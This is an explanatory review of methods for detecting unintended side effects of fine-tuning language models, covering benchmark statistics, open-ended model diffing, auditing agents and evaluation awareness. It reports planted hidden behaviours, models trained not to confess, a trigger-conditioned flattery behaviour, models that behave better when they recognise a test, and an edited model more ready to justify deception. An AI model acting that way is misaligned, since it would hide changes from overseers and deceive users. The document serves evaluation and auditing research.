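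Reading the training data would not reliably have predicted such effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 fine-tuning datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where chance was 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%, so asking one is worthwhile. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary training data may be easier to predict. A developer still has to test the trained model, and finding no leakage is reassuring only if the tests would have detected any that was there.

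### Sensitivity, false alarms and coverage

A battery's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a change of a given size in something it tests. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there is none. Its coverage is the share of possible leaks that any of its tests could detect at all, with likelier leaks counting for more. If these are s, f and c, the probability of a clean result despite a leak is

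c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − f).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that warmth training has leaked into another component. The battery covers half of the possible leaks, detects 80% of those it covers, and has a false alarm rate of 5%. A clean result lowers the chance of a leak only to 21%. If the battery detected every leak it covers, a clean result would lower the chance to 18%. Covering 90% of possible leaks instead would lower it to 11%, but adding questions to an existing test does not increase coverage.

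Researchers can measure a battery's sensitivity with a positive control, in which they plant a known change in a model and check whether the battery detects it. If the battery detects 14 out of 14 independently planted changes, they can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to changes of that kind is above 80%. To measure false alarms, they can compare two samples of answers from the same model. Coverage is harder to measure because nobody can list every possible leak. The best available check is probably to have one group plant changes and another group design the tests without knowing what the changes are.

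*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used both kinds of control. The planted change came from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The main test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would decline resources or access its task did not need. Two other tests covered acceptance of human oversight and refusal of harmful requests.

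To check for false alarms, 40 model versions each answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for two versions on the main test, one on oversight and none on harmful requests, so false alarms were no more common than expected. The main test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering. In Llama, or in Qwen without reasoning, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points for the same chance of detection. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the judge would.

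A single overall score can hide a leak. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training Qwen entirely on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for declining unneeded resources fell by about 18 points. With new questions, that drop was 12 points, still easily detectable. Averaging over models can also hide leaks. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with their originals, and in many categories of behaviour the variation in shifts between models was larger than the average shift.

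Kaplan's most important result is about reasoning. The table shows how many points lower Qwen's rate of aligned answers was on the main test than that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At the 75% dose, the result with reasoning on would pass an equivalence test with a margin of about 3 points. That would be correct for that setting, but an operator who switched reasoning off to save money would get a very different assistant. In a separate experiment at this dose, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide about four-fifths of the change. Kaplan tested only one small reasoning model, and its training examples contained no reasoning, which may be why the change affected its direct answers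 most.

A test can raise a false alarm because of noise or because the format of the model's answers has broken. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions and then gave them safety questions. Some models replied with a single letter, and an automated judge rated many of these replies unsafe. A developer could mistake this for a change in values when the model had only stopped writing sentences. Whether a model is judged safe could also depend on the benchmark and judge used.

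### From free answers to a tested difference

A fixed test detects only the changes that its designers thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the free-text answers that the original and changed models give to the same prompts. The researchers group the prompts by subject. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes in at most 100 words how the two sets differ.

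The description might fit only those 20 answers, so another language model tests it on new ones. This judge receives the description and one new answer with its prompt, but not the identity of the model that wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Pope and colleagues summarise the ratings with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the description does not help to tell the models apart, and 1 means that the ratings separate their answers perfectly.

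One set of prompts has 135 groups, so the researchers correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. They sort the M p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i/M,

where i is its position in the list. They confirm that description and all those before it. If only one of 135 descriptions passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the 41st can be as high as 0.015. The method aims to keep the expected share of false confirmations to 5%, or about two in 41.

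Finally, GPT-5 sorts the confirmed descriptions into themes, which are not themselves tested. The whole process costs about nine cents per description.

### Thirty-six planted personas

As a positive control, Pope and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 such personas, four times each, and looked for each one using prompts written for the other 35. For example, one prompt asked whether the model would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The original model cited science, while the model with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and dharma.

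Another language model judged whether each confirmed description matched the planted persona. At least one description matched in every run, and on average 65% of the 35 off-target prompt groups revealed the persona. The judge agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

The 65% is the more informative figure, because a run counted as a success if any of up to 35 descriptions matched. If none of the descriptions were right but the judge wrongly accepted 5% of them, it would still find a match in about 83% of runs with 35 descriptions. Recovery varied widely between personas. A wish to influence the world showed up in 88% of off-target groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because Gemini did not readily adopt it. Prompts about LGBTQ rights were still among the best at revealing other personas, and succeeded for 87% of them.

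These planted personas were much easier to detect than most leaks would be. Pope and colleagues chose personas that show clearly in writing, and the confirmed descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94. A warm model that gives in slightly more often than the original would be far harder to detect. Planting personas at several strengths, as Kaplan did with harmful advice, would show where detection starts to fail.

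### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then studied three models changed by other methods. They used three sets of prompts: statements that people with a given trait might make, openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete, and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many proposed differences they confirmed, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona statements (of 135) | Sentence completions (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
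|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning changed it most. The original model often wandered off topic or spoke as a human character. After training, it stayed on topic, reasoned step by step, rejected harm more consistently and described itself as an AI without personal goals.

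Each of the ten edits changed a single fact in Llama 3 8B. One, for example, changed the city where Abel Seyler died to Tirana. When the researchers asked the model to answer yes or no to the persona statements, the probability of "Yes" moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In free text, the edited model's answers shifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also answered personal questions in the style of a psychological questionnaire and was more willing to justify harm or deception for a good cause.

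The change in ethics is less certain than the drift towards Albania. According to one confirmed description, the edited model more readily treated deception and broken promises as means to a good end. But the description's AUC was only 0.58, and it also mentioned religious and psychological framings, which alone could have let the judge tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues caution that confirming a description does not confirm every clause in it. The result does not measure a change in values, but it is a good reason to test the edited model on choices between honesty and other aims.

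The unlearned model, a version of Llama 2 7B, showed no confirmed differences on persona statements. When it completed sentences about people and institutions, it left more blanks and gave vaguer, less accurate answers. None of the confirmed descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. A developer who tested only personality would have missed this damage.

Persona statements may still have changed slightly, even though no differences were confirmed. The judge rated 400 answers per description, twice as many as for the edited model, but a single real difference would still have needed an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. The confirmed differences in sentence completion averaged only 0.59. A widespread change of that size in persona statements is unlikely, however, because the average AUC across all proposed differences there was 0.50.

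The answer format matters because two models can both say "Yes" and then give very different reasons. After the reasoning training, the probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.04, yet the description of how the two models discussed them distinguished the models with an AUC of 0.90. Free-text answers reveal such differences, but only on subjects the prompts bring up.

The number of confirmed differences also depends on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the average number confirmed after the factual edits fell from 29 to 14 per set of prompts. According to every judge, though, the reasoning training changed the model most and unlearning changed it least. The method compares short, typical answers to single prompts, so it will usually miss rare behaviour and cannot show whether a model abandons a correct answer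 when the user objects.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two related methods. In one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers in each pair, and the researchers group the differences that recur. In the other, the researchers pass the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and look for features that are active more often for one model than the other. Both methods still need prompts that bring out the difference.

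### Auditing agents

An auditing agent writes its own prompts and can follow up on what it finds. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model receives a short "seed" instruction about what to investigate. It invents a situation, plays the user, simulates any software tools, and talks with the target model over several turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from the 181 seeds that came with Petri's second version and let each audit run for up to 30 turns.

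In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents succeed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to users and opposition to AI regulation. They used four training recipes for each behaviour and trained the 56 resulting models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. On models from the hardest training recipe, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

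These figures may overstate the agents' ability. The agents knew there was a behaviour to find, had ten guesses, and did not have to decide whether a model had changed. Narrow training also leaves traces, and *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the argument that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy targets. But the agent used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Giving the agent summaries of Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate to 30.9% and changed what it found. It identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri, and concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries spent much of their effort on ideas from those summaries. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model whose enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but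 agents mistook this change in style for sycophancy, which is closer to a change in belief.

Some behaviours appear only under a condition that the auditor has to guess. One model with a planted behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a limited set of the model's parameters on a small fixed dataset, which can bring out a hidden behaviour without the auditor knowing its trigger. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing methods.

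An agent's scores also depend on its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's absolute scores change with the mix of seeds, while relative scores remain informative. Audits before and after an intervention should therefore use the same auditor, seeds and background material, and each should be repeated several times.

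| Method | What it does best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Measures a known behaviour precisely | Behaviour that nobody thought to test, and changes that the answer format hides |
| Open-ended comparison | Finds unexpected differences in typical answers | Rare behaviour, longer conversations and subjects outside the prompts |
| Auditing agent | Follows up a suspicion over several turns | Behaviour far from its seeds, and evidence that it misinterprets |

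### Models that recognise a test

All three methods can fail if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose warmth training makes an assistant omit health warnings 10 percentage points more often, but only in conversations it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the battery will show a rise of only one percentage point.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They again measured success by AUC, here the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. This measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about being tested during a test. Searching a model's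 reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and deployment prompts in all six models it studied.

Comparing a model before and after training does not remove the problem, because training can change how readily it recognises tests. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in 11% to 15% of their reasoning. The figure was 34% after training on risky financial advice.

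Kaplan found no sign that test recognition affected the main results, since questions that looked more like tests did not show less change. But the questions averaged about 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, so there may have been too few natural ones for a fair comparison. Kaplan also finds it reassuring that, in one experiment, harmful examples in the prompt raised mentions of testing to 75% without making the model behave worse. However, one would expect the same result if the model kept behaving well because it recognised the test.

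More natural tests should help. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audits from real coding sessions because situations an auditor invents from scratch can be contrived or inconsistent. A similar test for a chat assistant could take real conversations, with the users' permission, and have the original and changed models each write the next reply.

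### A minimum battery

The following tests are a reasonable minimum for a developer who wants to change an assistant's style without changing its knowledge, beliefs or values.

| Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The same factual questions in multiple-choice form and in free text | Warm models lost accuracy on TriviaQA while most kept their MMLU scores |
| Challenges to the model's right and wrong answers, and tasks that depend on a fact | A model can state a fact but abandon it under pressure or fail to use it |
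| Matched-content pairs, with checks of length, format and coherence | These separate tone from advice, and keep broken replies from looking unsafe |
| Choices between conflicting aims, with the relevant facts supplied and a separate score for each kind of choice | One overall score can hide a large change, and a false belief can look like a change in values |
| Harmful and harmless requests, some worded like the training prompts | Refusals can change separately from other choices, or only in the trained format |
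| Open-ended comparison on persona statements, factual completions and ordinary user messages | Unlearning damaged factual completions without a detectable effect on persona statements |
| Conversations of several turns, some continuing real ones | Some behaviour takes time to appear, and invented situations can look like tests |

If the model can reason before answering, it should take every test with reasoning on and with reasoning off. The questions about values should be hard enough that the original model does not score near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to see a change. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions of this kind for the noisier models, and paraphrases do not count as separate questions. Rare harms require far more data, with about 4,000 independent replies from each model needed to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

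Experimenters should test the original model with the battery twice, to measure false alarms. They should also test several random seeds of both the style-trained models and the neutral runs.

Finally, the developer needs copies with planted changes, at least one for each component they hope to leave alone. Each planted change should be about as large as the smallest one that would matter. For values, the developer could train an adapter on friendly messages that omit health warnings, then scale it down until omissions rise by only 5 points on messages outside the battery. Someone who has not seen the battery should choose the subjects of those messages. If the battery does not reliably detect the planted change, the developer should report that component as untested rather than unchanged.
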